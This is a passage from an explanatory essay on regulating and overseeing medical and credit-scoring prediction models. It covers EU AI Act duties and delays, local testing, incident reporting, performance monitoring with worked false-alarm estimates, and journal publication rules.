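- **Post-market monitoring (Article 72).** The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use.
- **Incident reports (Article 73).** The provider must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

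Foreseeable misuse covers any use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour, whether or not anyone intends harm. An example is a bank applying a car-loan model to mortgages. If the predictable problems with a system are all honest mistakes, its provider could meet this part of Article 9 without considering criminals.

Owotogbe and colleagues explain that providers who break these rules may face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They also point out that the Act doesn't specify how to audit robustness. Someone still has to decide which changes a system should withstand and how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

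These duties have not started. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Cars come under separate vehicle approval laws, so most of the Act's duties won't apply to them directly.

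Most providers of the listed systems, including those for credit scoring, will assess their own compliance and give their technical files to authorities on request rather than to the public. The Act also exempts systems made solely for scientific research. It will therefore not require a credit scoring paper to include an out-of-time test, but a company that turns the paper's model into a product will have to show that it performs consistently.

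### Models that never become products

Most published models probably never reach anyone outside the research team. Medicine accounts for 15% of the 4.9 million publications that Méndez Isla and colleagues counted, or about 735,000. If every one of the 1,357 devices authorised by the FDA had come from a different paper, the share of papers that led to a device would be

1,357 / 735,000 = 0.2%

This is a rough estimate. Many of the papers use ordinary regression to study a disease and were never meant to produce a device. Hospitals also use models that aren't on the FDA's list, and other countries have their own products. But even if the true share were ten times as high, 98% of papers would not lead to a product.

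A missing external test weakens a paper's scientific claim and may waste other researchers' time even if nobody will use the model, but in a product it can harm patients or customers. Auditors who want to assess the risk to patients and customers should start with a list of products and look for the papers behind them, as the review of radiology products did, because an audit that starts with papers mostly measures the effect on research.

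Some products have no paper, as was true of Epic's sepsis model for years. When there is a paper, it may describe an older version of the product. A published study is therefore just one source for an overseer, and some of the most useful facts can come only from other people.

| What an overseer needs | What published papers usually supply | Who could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the method is sound in principle | A fairly full description | Independent experts can check it |
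| Proof that test data stayed separate | A short account of the split, sometimes with code | A validator with access to the data |
| Performance on local patients, borrowers or machines | A score on the authors' own data | The hospital, bank or factory, using a copy of the model |
| Performance this year | A score from one past period | Whoever runs the model, through monitoring |
| Which errors occur and how serious they are | An average score | The developer before sale, then staff who see errors in use |
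| How people respond to the output | Little, except in some trials | The hospital or bank, from records of overrides |
| The exact version tested | Often just a product or model name | The seller, with a notice for each update |
| Likely misuse | Rarely anything | The developer, with advice from fraud and security staff |

Papers supply the most information for the first row and the least where the answer depends on a particular place, time or version. Better papers could supply more for the rows on errors, versions and misuse, but they can't show how a model will perform on a bank's own customers next year.

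### Local testing before use

Hospitals and banks could be required to test each important model on their own data before relying on it. Such tests most directly address differences between places, and the Epic case shows how much they can reveal. If staff run the model without showing its output to the people making decisions, the test can also avoid harm, and treatment prompted by a prediction can't obscure whether the prediction was right.

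Testing a model locally mostly takes staff time, because someone has to establish the right answer for each case. A small rural hospital may have neither a data scientist nor enough patients, and a strict requirement to test locally could make it give up a model that would have helped. Hospitals could share the work by testing a model together, though a combined average could hide a failure at one of them. The best compromise is probably to require local tests only for models that could cause serious harm, and to let small hospitals rely on tests from similar hospitals until they have enough cases of their own.

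### Mandatory failure reports

Device manufacturers must already report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and US regulators have required reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Extending such duties to hospital prediction models or credit scoring would cost relatively little per incident, and one hospital's report could warn hundreds of others.

The main objection is that raw counts mislead. Suppose that hospitals report ten failures of one system and four of another:

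| | Failures reported | Times used | Failures per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| System B | 4 | 20,000 | 20 |

A system with more reported failures can still fail far less often per use if it is used much more. Regulators could correct for this by collecting the number of uses along with the failures. Unnoticed failures are harder to correct for. A system that misses a case of sepsis produces no error message, and the hospitals that look hardest for such misses will report the most. Failure reports are therefore good for finding new kinds of failure but poor for estimating how common they are.

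### Continuous monitoring

Monitoring can catch a model that worked well at first and then got worse. The delay depends on how long outcomes take to arrive. A bank often learns within weeks that a payment was fraudulent, but it may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults.

Rare outcomes also make a drop in performance slower to detect. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. With the usual 5% significance level, a hospital needs about 137 patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If it sees ten such patients a month, that takes more than a year. Monitoring changes in the inputs, such as patients' ages or the readings from a new machine, gives an earlier warning, but many such changes do no harm.

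False alarms are therefore the main objection. A hospital that checks 50 models every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check, can expect

50 × 12 × 0.05 = 30 false alarms a year

Staff would have to investigate each one, and might start to ignore them. The software also needs upkeep. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, found 28 free tools for testing how well models perform on changed or hostile inputs. In January 2026, the main code of only five had changed in the previous 180 days. A tool can still work without recent changes, but an organisation that depends on it may eventually have to maintain it alone.

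Monitoring makes most sense where outcomes are frequent and arrive quickly, as in card fraud. For a model that predicts kidney failure within five years, occasional careful tests are often a better use of money.

### Publication rules

Journals could refuse papers that lack an external test, a failure analysis or a misuse statement. Editors can apply such a rule without new laws, but it would make more work for authors and reviewers, mostly on models that nobody will ever use. A strict rule could also keep out useful early studies by researchers who have no access to a second hospital or factory.

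A narrower rule would avoid most of this. Authors who claim that a model is ready for use would have to test it on new data and analyse its failures, while others could publish if they clearly stated that they had not. The rule would also discourage authors from ending a paper about one hospital's records with a claim that the model can help doctors everywhere.

The more basic objection, that papers are the wrong place to look for evidence about products, is fair as far as regulators are concerned. A company may publish a thin paper, or none, and still give the regulator a thorough file, so demanding more from the paper could duplicate work without making the product safer. But hospitals and banks choosing a product can't read that file, and neither can researchers who might find a mistake the regulator missed.

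Regulators could require a one-page public record for every product, stating how many hospitals took part in a test, when it took place, which version it used and how many cases the model missed in each age group. Companies have good reasons to keep code and training data secret, but few to hide these facts. They should already have the information, so the record would take little work. The main objection is that a company could choose flattering figures, so the regulator would have to decide in advance which figures to require and check them against the confidential file.
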